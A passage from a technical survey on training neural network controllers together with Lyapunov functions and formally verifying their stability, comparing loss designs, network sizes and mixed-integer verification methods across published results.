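Adding a fixed amount m to F inside the ReLU would also create a margin, but not near the equilibrium. F is zero at the equilibrium, so a loss that requires F ≤ −m there can never be zero. A larger κ avoids this problem because its margin is proportional to V and shrinks with it. However, the margin is then thin near the equilibrium, so the verifier still needs small boxes there.

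### Which states enter the loss

Chang and colleagues first state their problem in terms of the worst violation in the domain, then minimise an average over samples. Averaging dilutes rare violations. If one state in a thousand violates the decrease condition by 0.1, the average is 0.0001, and other terms in the loss can easily outweigh its gradient. Minimising only the worst violation has the opposite problem, because each update corrects a single state and may make others worse.

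The counterexample-guided loop is a compromise between the two because it minimises the sum or average of all the bad violations it has stored. Yang and colleagues sum the loss over every counterexample collected so far, which makes training less likely to undo earlier repairs.

A solver used as the falsifier can find violations that gradient search misses, but its running time grows quickly with the controller's complexity, and training gets no new violations until a search finishes. Gradient search returns a large batch of violations at once on a GPU, and Yang and colleagues found that these were enough to guide training.

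However, whether a search finds violations depends on how thorough it is. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example. After long training on counterexamples for a 12-dimensional quadrotor, longer searches with more starting points often still found violations.

### How the region collapses

Because Yang and colleagues' loss takes a minimum, the learner can repair a violation in two ways. It can make V decrease along the trajectory from that state, or it can raise V there until the state is outside the sublevel set. The gradient always comes from the smaller of the two terms in the minimum.

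For example, the weak controller u = −0.2x multiplies the squared distance V by 0.9604 per step, so F = 0.0604V when κ = 0.1. Let ρ = 2. Where V = 1, F is 0.06 and ρ − V is 1, so gradient descent lowers F. Where V = 1.95, F is 0.118 but ρ − V is only 0.05, so gradient descent raises V instead. This pushes states near the border out of the region. The border then moves inward, and the states now nearest to it become the easiest to push out. If no other term opposes this, the loss can reach zero with almost no states left in the region.

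Yang and colleagues counter this shrinking in two ways. First, they tie ρ to V. In each round, they search the edge of the box for the smallest value of V and set ρ to γ times that value, with γ above 1. Multiplying V by 1,000 then also multiplies ρ by 1,000, so rescaling V can't shrink the region. The region always reaches the edge of the box somewhere, although it may still be very thin.

The second device is a term that names the states the region should contain:

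the sum of ReLU(V(x)/ρ − 1) over a set of candidate states.

A candidate state adds nothing to the loss once it is inside the sublevel set. While it is outside, the gradient lowers V at that state relative to ρ. Scattered candidates may pull the region in conflicting directions and make the decrease condition harder to satisfy, so they need to be chosen with some care. Yang and colleagues start with states on a single level set of the LQR Lyapunov function. Once the region is reasonably large, they move the candidates to just outside its current border. This gives much more control over where the region grows than Chang and colleagues' term does, but it requires a reference function to start from.

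The full loss adds a penalty on the size of the weights and, if the controller receives only part of the state, a term for the accuracy of the network that estimates the rest. The region term opposes the violation loss near the border, so if it is weighted too heavily, the region includes states that the controller cannot stabilise.

In the instructions for their code, Yang and colleagues describe what to do in that case. The user stops training on the Lyapunov loss and lowers γ until gradient search finds no more violations, then bisects with the verifier to find the largest ρ that passes. In their pendulum example, bisection raised ρ from the training estimate of about 604 to about 708 without changing any weights. However, each bisection step requires a new verification run, so this increase takes additional verifier time.

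Other designs also reward the size of the region directly. *Neural-NPV Control* adds a growth term in its second stage, and *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) introduces a loss intended to let the estimated region grow during training.

### Starting from a controller that already works

Training from random weights can fail even with a suitable loss. The counterexamples come from the current pair, and if that pair is poor, they appear faster than the learner can remove them. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) reports that joint training from random weights often fails to converge. Its method therefore first trains the controller to imitate LQR, then trains V alone, and then trains both together on counterexamples. Yang and colleagues' code instructions recommend training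 first on a box a tenth of the final size, then using each trained pair to initialize training on a larger box.

These starting points limit what the loss can achieve. LQR relies on a linear approximation near the target, and a fixed box must be chosen before anyone knows how far the region of attraction extends. Li and colleagues blame both for the small regions that earlier methods certified.

### Two-stage training in continuous time

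Their own method starts from a theorem of Vladimir Zubov that describes the exact region of attraction. Suppose a function W is zero at the equilibrium, lies between 0 and 1 elsewhere in some set, approaches 1 at its border, and satisfies a certain differential equation inside it. The set is then the whole region of attraction. In the form Li and colleagues use, the equation is

∇W(x)·f(x, π(x)) = −a(1 + W(x))(1 − W(x))‖x‖ᵖ

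for positive constants a and p. Its solution is W(x) = tanh(a × the integral of ‖x(t)‖ᵖ over the trajectory that starts at x). A trajectory that never settles has an infinite integral, so W is 1 there.

In the continuous version of the running example, ẋ = −x, the distance to the origin shrinks like e⁻ᵗ, so with p = 2 the integral is ‖x‖²/2 and W(x) = tanh(a‖x‖²/2). W stays below 1 at every state, as it should, because every trajectory converges.

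The equation fixes how fast W falls, whereas the Lyapunov risk only requires that W fall. If training satisfies the equation closely, V has a built-in margin of a(1 − V²)‖x‖ᵖ. This margin vanishes at the equilibrium and as V approaches 1 at the border. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues find that the remaining violations tend to lie near the two ends of the verified range of V.

The first stage trains V to satisfy the equation and match the integral. Simulating every trajectory until it converges would take too long, so each simulation runs for about 50 one-millisecond steps, and V's value at the end point is used for the rest of the integral. The controller has a separate loss, the average of V̇ with V held fixed. This loss has no ReLU, so it keeps pushing the controller to make V fall faster even where V is already falling, which should also widen the margin.

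The size of the region depends on which states are used for training. Gradient search finds these states, half inside the current estimate of the region and half where V is close to 1. Li and colleagues warn that training only on states outside the region can make it collapse towards the origin, while training only on states inside gives no signal to enlarge it. Uniform sampling does not produce a balanced mixture in higher dimensions. For a cart-pole, the final region filled less than 1 percent of the training box, so nearly all uniform samples would have been outside it.

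The training box grows as well. The method periodically simulates trajectories that start in the current region, keeps those that converge, and sets the box to contain the farthest states they reach, plus a margin. In one run on a double integrator, a point mass that the controller pushes along a line, the box grew from ±1 in both coordinates to ±27.6 in position and ±9.6 in speed.

The second stage is ordinary counterexample-guided training. Gradient search finds states where V̇ is positive within a band of values of V, and the loss is ReLU(V̇) at those states. Unlike Yang and colleagues' loss, this one can't be reduced directly by raising V above a threshold. Another term keeps V near its earlier value at the origin and near 1 on the edge of the box, so that fixing violations doesn't reshape the region.

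### What the two stages gained

Li and colleagues compare the volumes of their regions with those of three discrete-time methods, running each method five times. The table gives average volumes for some of the systems:

| System | State dimension | Best earlier method | Two-stage training | How they checked the two-stage region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 130 | 303 | Proof |
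| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 488 | 2,947 | Proof |
| Path tracking, strong steering | 2 | 24 | 122 | Proof |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.93 | 306 | Proof |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 45 | 6.6 million | Gradient search only |

Li and colleagues summarise the gain as 5 to 150,000 times, but by their own figures it is only 2.3 to 6 times over the best earlier method on each two-dimensional system. The largest gain is for the quadrotor, where there is no proof of convergence. They left Chang and colleagues' method out of the comparison, partly because its code did not keep the target an equilibrium in the path-following task.

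Some of the gain comes from being able to enlarge the training box. Yang and colleagues trained on the pendulum over a box from −12 to 12 in each coordinate. That box has an area of 576, so whatever loss they used, no region certified inside it could have an area near 2,947.

An ablation on the cart-pole better isolates the effect of the training method. Every run that used both stages passed formal verification. No run passed with uniform random samples in place of the balanced ones, or with counterexample training alone. After the first stage alone, all sampled trajectories converged, but every pair failed both the gradient search and formal verification. The first stage therefore produces a working controller, and the second removes the violations that would prevent a proof. The ablation reports only how many runs passed, so it doesn't show how much verifier time either stage saves on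 pairs that can be verified.

Li and colleagues also report faster verification, but the speed-up comes from changing the solver, so it doesn't show whether the new loss makes a pair easier to verify. They extended α,β-CROWN to bound the gradient of V, with tighter linear bounds for the derivatives of tanh and the sigmoid. On their two-dimensional systems, this was roughly 30 to 10,000 times faster than dReal, taking 3 to 4 seconds where dReal took from about 2 minutes to almost 11 hours.

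They also replaced the bisection over thresholds with a single verification run. Their verifier checks the states where V lies between c₁ and c₂, and if it finds a violation near one end of that range, it moves that end inward past the violation. Any box it has already verified stays verified, because narrowing the range only removes requirements.

The network V is not exactly zero at the equilibrium, so the verifier leaves out the states where V is below c₁. It proves only that every trajectory from the larger set enters this small set in finite time and stays there, which is weaker than convergence to the equilibrium. In the formally verified examples, the excluded set took up less than 0.1 percent of the region.

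Verification was also still slow beyond two dimensions. The cart-pole took about 21 hours. For the quadrotor, a run of about 58 hours proved only that trajectories starting where V ≤ 0.2 stay there. The verifier did this by checking the decrease condition in a thin band, with V between 0.2 and 0.20001. The new training method made much larger regions possible, but a larger region gives the verifier more to check.

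### Letting V rise for a step

All the losses so far require V to fall at every step. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, relax this requirement. Their condition looks M steps ahead and requires a weighted average of the future values of V to be small enough:

(1/M)(σ₁V(x₁) + … + σ_M V(x_M)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x₀),

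where x₀ is the current state, x₁ to x_M are the next M states, and the weights σ are positive and add up to at least M. At least one of the future values must then be no greater than (1 − κ)V(x₀), since otherwise their weighted average would be too large. So V reaches a lower value within M steps, and the argument can start again from there.

For the pendulum with M = 2, Long and colleagues used weights of 0.4 and 1.6. With κ = 0.1, V may rise by half on the first step if it is at most three quarters of its original value after the second. The trajectory may leave the sublevel set after the first step, so the set is no longer invariant. The verifier must therefore check that all M successors remain in the box.

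Most of the paper certifies controllers that reinforcement learning has already produced, with horizons of 15 and 20 steps and checks on sampled states only. But Long and colleagues did also use the condition in joint training. They put the multi-step expression in place of F in Yang and colleagues' loss, added up H over all M successors, kept the region term, and verified the trained pairs with α,β-CROWN. The volumes of the certified regions were:

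| System | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 42.9 | 76.7 | 89.6 |
| Path tracking | 21.8 | 23.4 | 23.9 |
| Planar quadrotor | 103.3 | 109.5 | 113.5 |

The region roughly doubled for the pendulum and grew by about 10 percent for the other two systems. But verification took longer, because the verifier has to bound several successive states and their weighted sum.

A looser condition need not be quicker to check. In the running example, with V = |x|, u = −x and weights 0.4 and 1.6, proving with interval bounds that the weighted average is below V for x from 0.1 to 1 takes 15 boxes. The one-step condition takes 25, because V falls less in one step than in two. But the two-step check passes each box through the controller twice, so it needs 30 passes instead of 25. With a larger network, the bounds also loosen with each pass, which can cancel the extra margin from the second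 step.

It is hard to tell what caused the gain in size, for two reasons. First, Long and colleagues chose the weights for M = 2 and M = 3 by grid search, whereas with M = 1 there is nothing to choose, so the longer horizons had more attempts. Second, the same κ is a weaker requirement over three steps than over one, because V only has to reach the lower value at some point within the horizon. A one-step loss with a smaller κ might recover part of the gain without the extra passes through the controller.

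## How much do small networks and simple Lyapunov functions help?

The verifier has to bound every hidden unit in the controller and in the Lyapunov function V, so one way to speed it up is to use fewer units. All the main systems do this, and none of their controllers has more than 32 hidden units. None of their papers measures how much longer a larger controller would take to verify, but there is better evidence about V.

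### The networks in use

The table lists the number of units in each hidden layer. Several systems use leaky ReLUs, which multiply a negative input by a small constant instead of returning zero. A leaky ReLU has one kink, like an ordinary ReLU, and is just as hard to verify.

| Source | System | State dimension | Controller | Lyapunov function | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Pendulum | 2 | almost always linear | two-layer tanh network | dReal |
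| Dai and colleagues | Pendulum | 2 | 2, 2 (leaky ReLU) | 8, 4, 4 (leaky ReLU) | MILP |
| Dai and colleagues | Planar quadrotor | 6 | 6, 4 (leaky ReLU) | 10, 10, 4 (leaky ReLU) | MILP |
| Dai and colleagues | 3D quadrotor | 12 | 16, 8 (leaky ReLU) | 16, 12, 8 (leaky ReLU) | MILP |
| Wu and colleagues | Path tracking | 2 | linear, or 8, 8 (ReLU) | ReLU network, widths not stated | MILP |
| Yang and colleagues | Pendulum, path tracking | 2 | 8, 8, 8, 8 (leaky ReLU) | 16, 16, 8 (leaky ReLU) | α,β-CROWN |
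| Yang and colleagues | Pendulum, angle sensor only | 4 | 8, 8, 8 (leaky ReLU) | quadratic | α,β-CROWN |
| Yang and colleagues | Planar quadrotor, without and with lidar | 6 and 8 | 8, 8 (leaky ReLU) | quadratic | α,β-CROWN |
| Shi and colleagues | Pendulum, path tracking | 2 | four layers, 8 units wide (ReLU) | 16, 16, 8 (leaky ReLU) | α,β-CROWN |
| Shi and colleagues | All larger systems | 4 to 8 | two layers, 8 units wide (ReLU) | quadratic | α,β-CROWN |
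| *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* | Pendulum, path tracking | 2 | 177 weights and biases (ReLU) | six kinds | MILP or a quadratic version of it |

Shi and colleagues count the output layer as one of V's layers. If they count the controller's layers the same way, their pendulum controller has three hidden layers, while Yang and colleagues list four. Shi and colleagues followed Yang and colleagues' released code, which they say differs slightly from the published description. A network with two inputs, three hidden layers of 8 units and one output has 177 weights and biases, so the controller in the last row is probably the same size.

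The number of hidden units is a poor predictor of verification time across systems. The decrease condition contains the controller once and V twice, at the current state and at the next one. For Yang and colleagues' pendulum, the condition therefore has 32 + 2 × 40 = 112 hidden units. Their planar quadrotor has a quadratic V, so its condition has only the controller's 16. Yet verification took 33 seconds for the pendulum and 1.1 hours for the quadrotor. The quadrotor's four extra state variables and harder dynamics evidently added more time than its smaller networks saved.

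In Dai and colleagues' experiments, the networks in the decrease condition have 46 hidden units in total for the pendulum and 116 for the 3D quadrotor. These counts include the network that approximates the dynamics. With the same training method, the average time to find a verified controller and Lyapunov function rose from 224 seconds for the pendulum to 66 hours for the quadrotor. But the state dimension also rose from 2 to 12, so these figures don't show how much of the increase came from the larger networks.

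### What is known about the controller's size

None of these papers varies the controller's size while keeping the system, V and the training method fixed. The nearest thing to such a test comes from Wu and colleagues, who trained two versions of their path-tracking controller. One started from LQR, which is linear. The other started from a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 8 units, trained by reinforcement learning. They ran both versions with their own MILP-based verifier and again with dReal in its place:

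| Starting controller | Time with MILP | Success with MILP | Time with dReal | Success with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (LQR) | 9.8 s | 100% | 421 s | 60% |
| ReLU network | 14 s | 100% | 600 s | 0% |

The times cover the whole training loop but not the 155 seconds of reinforcement learning. With sixteen hidden units, the MILP version performed about the same, but the dReal version went from six successes in ten to none. This fits the earlier point that SMT solvers handle nested functions badly. The two controllers also began with different behaviour, so size may not fully explain the drop.

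A small controller can also be too simple for its task. Chang and colleagues defend linear controllers by citing evidence that they are enough even for hard reinforcement learning problems, but Dai and colleagues' planar quadrotor is a counterexample. In simulations from 10,000 random starting states, a controller with only ten hidden units brought the quadrotor to the target from 9,996 of them, while LQR, which is linear, succeeded from 8,078. Part of the gap is because LQR ignores the limits on rotor thrust. When Dai and colleagues raised those limits, LQR succeeded from many of the states where it had failed. A few hidden units can therefore help a lot, but no one has shown how much a hundred more would add on these tasks.

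In this work, the clearest drawback of small networks was a less accurate model of the dynamics. For the 3D quadrotor, the dynamics network had a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁴, compared with about 10⁻⁶ for the other systems. Dai and colleagues explain that a more accurate network would have been too large for their solver. When they simulated the controller with the original equations of motion, V sometimes rose along the way, but the quadrotor always reached the target.

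### Building the equilibrium into the controller

A designer can also shrink the verification problem by choosing a form for the networks that satisfies some of the conditions whatever the weights are. Yang and colleagues, like Dai and colleagues before them, compute the input as

u = clamp(φ(x) − φ(x*) + u*),

where φ is the controller's network, u* is the input that holds the system at the target x*, and "clamp" cuts off any value beyond the motor's limits.

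The subtraction makes the target an exact equilibrium. Without it, a tiny error in φ at the target would make a proof impossible. If the controller in the one-coordinate running example, x⁺ = x + 0.1u, learned u = −x + 0.01, the state would settle at 0.01 instead of 0. With V(x) = |x|, the decrease condition would fail for every x from about −0.0005 to 0.01. No other V could fix this, because a state that starts at the target would move away from it.

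Subtracting φ(x*) adds no work for the verifier. Once training ends, φ(x*) is a fixed number, so the subtraction only changes a constant in the network's last layer.

When the controller sees only sensor readings, the same subtraction adds work for the verifier. Another network, the observer, estimates the state and corrects the estimate at each step according to the gap between the actual reading and the predicted one. Yang and colleagues want the correction to be zero when that gap is zero, so they subtract the observer's output for a zero gap. That output isn't a constant because it depends on the current estimate, so the verifier has to bound two copies of the observer, which adds 16 hidden units for the quadrotor with lidar. The two copies' outputs largely cancel when the gap is small, but interval bounds miss this kind of cancellation.

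### Clamping the input

The clamp ensures that the proof never relies on a torque the motor can't deliver. If the limits are lo and up, Dai and colleagues write it with two ReLUs:

clamp(y) = up − ReLU(up − lo − ReLU(y − lo)).

The clamp therefore adds two units per control input, but it can also tighten the bounds. The padded controller from earlier always returns −x, yet for x between −1 and 1, interval propagation only bounds its output between −41 and 41. With a motor limit of 1, the clamp narrows this range to between −1 and 1, which shrinks the range of the next state from ±5.1 to ±1.1. If the bounds show that φ is above the limit throughout a box, the control input there equals the limit, so loose bounds inside the controller's network don't affect the proof for that box.

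### Making V positive by design

If V is positive by design, the verifier can skip the search for states where V ≤ 0, which dReal has to run in Chang and colleagues' method.

Subtracting the network's value at the target makes V zero there, but it doesn't make V positive elsewhere. The target most likely lies inside one of a ReLU network's linear pieces, where V is negative on one side of the target unless it is zero throughout that piece. Dai and colleagues therefore add a weighted 1-norm of x − x*, which rises in every direction from the target. If the weights are large enough, V is positive near the target, but it may still be negative further away, so they check that it is positive with a separate MILP.

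Yang and colleagues also take the absolute value of the network's part, so they don't need this check. This adds one absolute value each time V appears, which means two in the decrease condition. An absolute value has a single kink, so it is about as hard for the verifier to handle as one more ReLU. The check it replaces was the easier of the two, because it involved V only once and didn't involve the controller or the dynamics.

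A positive V can still have an unhelpful shape. If φ_V, the network inside V, falls below its value at the target somewhere, the absolute value turns that dip into a hill surrounded by a valley where only the norm term remains. V is already low in the valley, so it is harder to decrease further. Training must still remove such features.

Wu and colleagues also tried setting every bias in V to zero, which makes V zero at the origin automatically. They used this form for the cart-pole and the planar take-off and landing aircraft, and note that it removes many trainable parameters. It also makes V less flexible, because doubling the input to a ReLU network without biases doubles its output. All the network's sublevel sets are therefore scaled copies of one shape, however many units it has.

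### Quadratic and neural Lyapunov functions

A quadratic V, in the form Yang and colleagues use, is

V(x) = (x − x*)ᵀ(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*),

where R is a trainable matrix, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number. It is positive away from the target for any R, has a single minimum and contains no ReLUs. In six dimensions the matrix in the middle has only 21 distinct entries.

A piecewise linear V can be easier to bound than a quadratic one. In the one-coordinate example with u = −x, linear bound propagation proves with one box that V(x) = |x| decreases for all x from 0.1 to 1. For V(x) = x², the verifier has to bound (0.9x)² from above by a straight line through its endpoints and x² from below by a tangent. Even with the best tangent, the proof succeeds on a box only if its upper end is less than about 2.55 times its lower end, so covering the same range takes three boxes. Each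 tenfold reduction in the lower end of the range adds about 2.5 boxes. A quadratic V does have an advantage over a network with dozens of ReLUs, many of which may be unstable at once.

A quadratic V has a drawback, though, because its sublevel sets are always ellipsoids. An ellipsoid that fits inside a box fills at most 79 percent of it in two dimensions, 8 percent in six and 1.6 percent in eight. Yang and colleagues' property avoids this limit, but an ellipsoid will still be a poor fit for a true region of attraction with a curved or irregular border.

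Yang and colleagues say that quadratic Lyapunov functions are often easier to train and neural ones are more expressive. They tried both on a pendulum with only an angle sensor and a motor that can exert somewhat more torque than gravity. They trained the neural function over a box about four times the volume of the box used for the quadratic one. This suggests that the neural function can cover a larger region, but the training box is not a certified region, and they don't report verification times for the two versions.

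On the cart-pole, a quadratic V has not been the limiting factor in the size of the certified region so far. Shi and colleagues certified a region with a volume of 1.35 using a quadratic V, whereas the ReLU network V trained with Wu and colleagues' method gave 0.037. The 36-fold gain can't be attributed to the quadratic form, because the training methods also differ greatly.

### Six Lyapunov functions with one controller size

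*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) has the most direct comparison. It holds the controller at 177 weights and biases and tries six forms of V on the pendulum and on path tracking, with five random seeds each. The five neural forms have similar numbers of weights, from 321 to 342:

- a plain ReLU network minus its value at the origin, which is the only form whose positivity needs checking;
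- the ReLU of that difference, plus a small multiple of the 1-norm;
- an input-convex network, whose weights between hidden layers are never negative, so that V is a convex function of the state, plus a small multiple of the 1-norm;
- the same convex network plus a small multiple of the squared distance;
- a Polyak-Łojasiewicz network, described below;
- a quadratic function.

The Polyak-Łojasiewicz network is V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖², where G is a network that maps the state space to itself. G is guaranteed by construction to scale every distance by a factor between μ and ν, here 0.5 and 2, so V lies between 0.125‖x‖² and 2‖x‖². The farthest point of a level set is therefore at most four times as far from the origin as the nearest, so the region inside it cannot be very thin.

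Each round of the counterexample-guided loop consists of 500 epochs of joint training followed by an attempt to verify the whole box. Each run had a time limit of 15 minutes. The table shows averages. The times include training and verification but not the initial imitation of LQR.

| Lyapunov function | Pendulum: rounds | Time | Area | Path tracking: rounds | Time | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
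| Plain network | 5.4 | 101 s | 40 | 5.4 | 92 s | 9.8 |
| ReLU plus 1-norm | 9.4 | 158 s | 25 | 7.2 | 104 s | 7.4 |
| Convex plus 1-norm | 5.4 | 102 s | 50 | 3.4 | 65 s | 8.7 |
| Convex plus squared distance | 5.25 | 196 s | 34 | 4.2 | 111 s | 9.3 |
| Polyak-Łojasiewicz | 1.0 | 94 s | 132 | 1.4 | 107 s | 13.6 |
| Quadratic | 1.0 | 11 s | 60 | 1.0 | 11 s | 12.1 |

Every run succeeded within the limit except one of the five pendulum runs with the convex network plus squared distance, so success rates barely differ between the forms of Lyapunov function.

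The quadratic function took about a ninth as long as the plain network and certified a larger area on both systems. But these results don't measure the benefit of jointly training a simpler V, because the experiment kept the quadratic function fixed and trained only the controller. The controller also started as an imitation of LQR, which may have favored the quadratic V because a suitable quadratic function always exists for LQR near the target.

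The Polyak-Łojasiewicz network needed fewer rounds than the plain network but took about as long, slightly less on the pendulum and slightly more on path tracking. Much of that time was spent on training. Training V alone for 500 epochs took about 36 seconds, compared with 7 for the plain network. The published times don't separate training from verification within a round, so it's unclear whether these functions were easier to verify.

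Removing the positivity check didn't help by itself. The version with a ReLU and a 1-norm didn't need the check, but it took more rounds and more time on both systems than the plain network, which had to pass it. This may be because the ReLU returns zero wherever the network's output falls below its value at the origin. At those states the network gets no gradient, and V reduces to its small norm term.

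Using a squared term alongside a ReLU network in V increased the running time. The two convex forms differ only in the term added to the network, but a squared term turns the MILP into a mixed-integer quadratic program. This program is generally nonconvex here because the decrease condition subtracts one square from another. On the pendulum, both forms needed about the same number of rounds, but the version with squares took about twice as long. Times varied widely between seeds, so five runs give only a rough estimate of the slowdown. The quadratic V also leads to a quadratic program, but V adds no ReLUs to it.

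The areas depend partly on the certification rule, and the paper uses the older rule, which favours round sublevel sets over elongated ones. The design of the Polyak-Łojasiewicz network limits this elongation, and bringing μ and ν closer together gave even larger pendulum regions in most cases.

The paper also enlarges the regions without retraining, by verifying one ring after another around the box until one fails verification. After this step, the Polyak-Łojasiewicz network still gave the largest average area on the pendulum, 821 against 324 for the quadratic function. On path tracking, the quadratic function gave a larger area than the Polyak-Łojasiewicz network, 56 against 24, because verification with it reached much further out.

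Both test systems are easy, with two state variables and generous input limits. The pendulum's motor can produce about eight times gravity's maximum torque. A weaker motor often has to swing the pendulum back and forth to raise it, and an ellipsoid may then fit the region of attraction much worse.

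## Does fixing ReLUs on or off speed up mixed-integer verification?

A designer can try to use ReLUs that rarely switch, rather than fewer ReLUs. A MILP solver spends most of its effort on unstable ReLUs, whose input may be positive or negative within the box, so a large network with few unstable ReLUs can be easier to verify than a small network with many. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) expect a network with 100 unstable ReLUs out of 1,000 to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that are all unstable. They trained image classifiers to have few unstable ReLUs, which made the solver 4 to 13 times faster on handwritten digits. Nobody appears to have published an attempt to do the same for a controller trained jointly with a Lyapunov function, so the case for it rests on how the method works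 and on results from other kinds of network.

### What the solver does with a ReLU

In the encoding from the first section, a ReLU has input y between l and h and output w, and the variable β is either 0 or 1:

w ≥ 0, w ≥ y, w ≤ hβ, w ≤ y − l(1 − β).

Choosing β fixes the unit on or off and restricts the state to the part of the box where the unit behaves that way.

The solver rarely has to try every combination, because it uses branch-and-bound, splitting on units instead of boxes. It first lets each β take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the problem into a much easier linear program. The maximum of this relaxed problem is a certified bound on the violation, and if it is not positive, the proof is finished. Otherwise the solver picks a β with a fractional value, sets it to 0 in one subproblem and to 1 in another, and repeats the process on each.

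How much branching this takes depends on the bounds l and h. At y = 0, the error in the relaxed problem can reach −lh/(h − l), the same as in linear bound propagation, so multiplying both bounds by ten makes the maximum error ten times as large. Loose bounds don't change the exact answer, but they weaken every relaxed problem. Dai and colleagues mention three ways to compute the bounds: interval propagation, a linear program for each unit, and a MILP for each unit. Each gives tighter bounds than the one before it but takes longer.

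A stable ReLU needs no β, because the solver can replace it with w = y or w = 0. Each ReLU that becomes stable therefore halves the worst-case number of on-off patterns, as *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) points out, and ten reduce it by a factor of 1,024.

An unstable leaky ReLU, with slope c for negative inputs, also needs one binary variable β. Its last two inequalities become w ≤ cy + (1 − c)hβ and w ≤ y − (1 − c)l(1 − β). The gap in the relaxed problem is 1 − c times the gap for an ordinary ReLU, so it is 10 percent smaller when c = 0.1.

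### Counting the yes-or-no variables in a closed loop

Take the one-coordinate running example, x⁺ = x + 0.1u, and write the controller u = −x as −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Let V(x) = |x|, which is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The decrease condition then contains six ReLUs: two in the controller, two in V(x) and two in V(x⁺). With interval bounds, the number of binary variables depends on the box:

| Range of x | Range of x⁺ from intervals | Binary variables |
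|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | −1.1 to 1.1 | 6 |
| 0 to 1 | −0.1 to 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 0 to 0.99 | 0 |

On the widest box there are 64 combinations, but only two can occur away from the origin, one for each sign of x. On the box from 0 to 1, the units in V(x⁺) look unstable only because the intervals are loose. The true range of x⁺ is 0 to 0.9, and a linear program would find this range, which would remove both variables. On the last box, a single linear program proves that V falls by at least 0.01.

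Dai and colleagues' pendulum needs at most 52 binary variables, 36 of them for V. The hidden layers contribute ten from the network that approximates the dynamics, four from the controller, and 32 from V, which has 16 hidden units and appears twice. The clamp on the motor torque adds two, and the 1-norm inside V adds four, one per state coordinate each time V appears. Because V appears twice, making one of its ReLUs stable can save two variables, while making one in the controller stable saves only one.

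### Training on the solver's worst violation

Dai and colleagues solve two MILPs in each round to find the largest violations of the positivity condition and the decrease condition, respectively. They use the results either for ordinary counterexample-guided training or for gradient descent directly on the worst violation, and compare the two methods.

Gradient descent on the worst violation requires the derivative of an MILP's maximum with respect to the weights. Once the solver has finished, fixing every β at its optimal value and keeping only the constraints that hold with equality leaves a system of linear equations. Its solution is an explicit function of the weights, so ordinary backpropagation applies.

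For example, let u = −kx and V(x) = |x| on the box from −1 to 1, with κ = 0.1. For gains k up to 10, the violation at x is (1 − 0.1k)|x| − 0.9|x|. If k is below 1, the violation is largest at the edge of the box, where it equals 0.1 − 0.1k. A controller with k = 0.2 therefore has a worst violation of 0.08. The derivative with respect to k is −0.1, so gradient descent raises the gain until the violation reaches zero at k = 1. The derivative exists only while a tiny change in the weights leaves the optimal β and the set of constraints that hold with equality unchanged.

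The table shows average times for training and verification combined, on fairly small boxes. The binary variable counts are upper bounds calculated from the network sizes.

| System | State dimension | Binary variables, at most | Stored counterexamples | Worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 52 | 8.4 s | 224 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 88 | 948 s | 1,005 s |
| 3D quadrotor | 12 | 148 | no result in 5 days | 65.7 hours |

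Training on the worst violation was much slower on the pendulum, but it was the only method that worked on the 3D quadrotor. On the planar quadrotor, it reduced the loss steadily, even though each update corrects only one state. With stored counterexamples, the loss fluctuated wildly. Dai and colleagues suspect that training on stored counterexamples overfitted to those states and caused violations elsewhere. They do not consider the comparison conclusive. They made only three runs on the 3D quadrotor, and the planar quadrotor averages exclude two runs with stored counterexamples that reached a six-hour limit.

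Verifying a wider box took far longer. Making the pendulum's box five times as wide in both coordinates raised the time from a few minutes to as much as three hours. For the planar quadrotor, a box five to ten times as wide took a day instead of 20 minutes. A wider box tends to make more ReLUs unstable and loosens the bounds on those already unstable. It also makes training harder, and the published times do not separate the two effects. Neither training method encourages fewer unstable ReLUs.

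### Dividing the region into cells

Wu and colleagues keep the true dynamics. They divide the region into small cells, bound the dynamics between linear functions on each cell, and solve a separate MILP for each one.

Their general method builds these linear functions by starting at a corner of the cell and assuming the dynamics rise or fall as fast as their Lipschitz constant allows. Where the dynamics are convex or concave in one coordinate and monotone in the others, a tangent and a secant give much tighter bounds. For the sine of an angle between 0.5 and 0.6, the Lipschitz bounds end up 0.2 apart, while a tangent and a secant stay within 0.001 of each other.

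For the cart-pole, Wu and colleagues divide the pole's angle and angular speed into pieces 0.1 or 0.05 wide, giving about 400 cells. For the planar take-off and landing aircraft, they divide the angle into pieces of 0.25 and three speeds into pieces of 0.5, giving 512 cells. If the verifier checks the cells one after another, it can save time by rechecking only those that failed until they all pass, then checking the whole region again.

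The training loss at a state is ReLU(V(x⁺) − V(x) + η), where η sets how far V should fall, plus terms that keep V positive. With this loss and the gradient search described earlier, all ten runs on each system ended with a pair verified outside a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, which the verifier leaves out. Runs took seconds on the two-dimensional systems, but averaged 54 minutes on the cart-pole and 13 hours on the aircraft. Replacing the MILP solver with dReal reduced the pendulum's time from 8 seconds to 6, but no run on the cart-pole succeeded within 2 hours, and none on the aircraft within 24.

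Wu and colleagues use these cells to tighten the bounds on the dynamics, so they split only some of the coordinates. For the pendulum, they split the angle but not the speed, which still ranges from −12 to 12 in every cell. A ReLU that depends on speed will therefore probably stay unstable in most cells.

Their encoding also makes no use of the ReLUs that do become stable. For each cell, interval propagation gives a single number M that bounds the absolute value of every ReLU's input, and the encoding then gives every ReLU the bounds −M and M. A ReLU whose input lies between 2 and 3 therefore still gets a binary variable and a looser relaxation than necessary. The solver's preprocessing may remove some of these binary variables.

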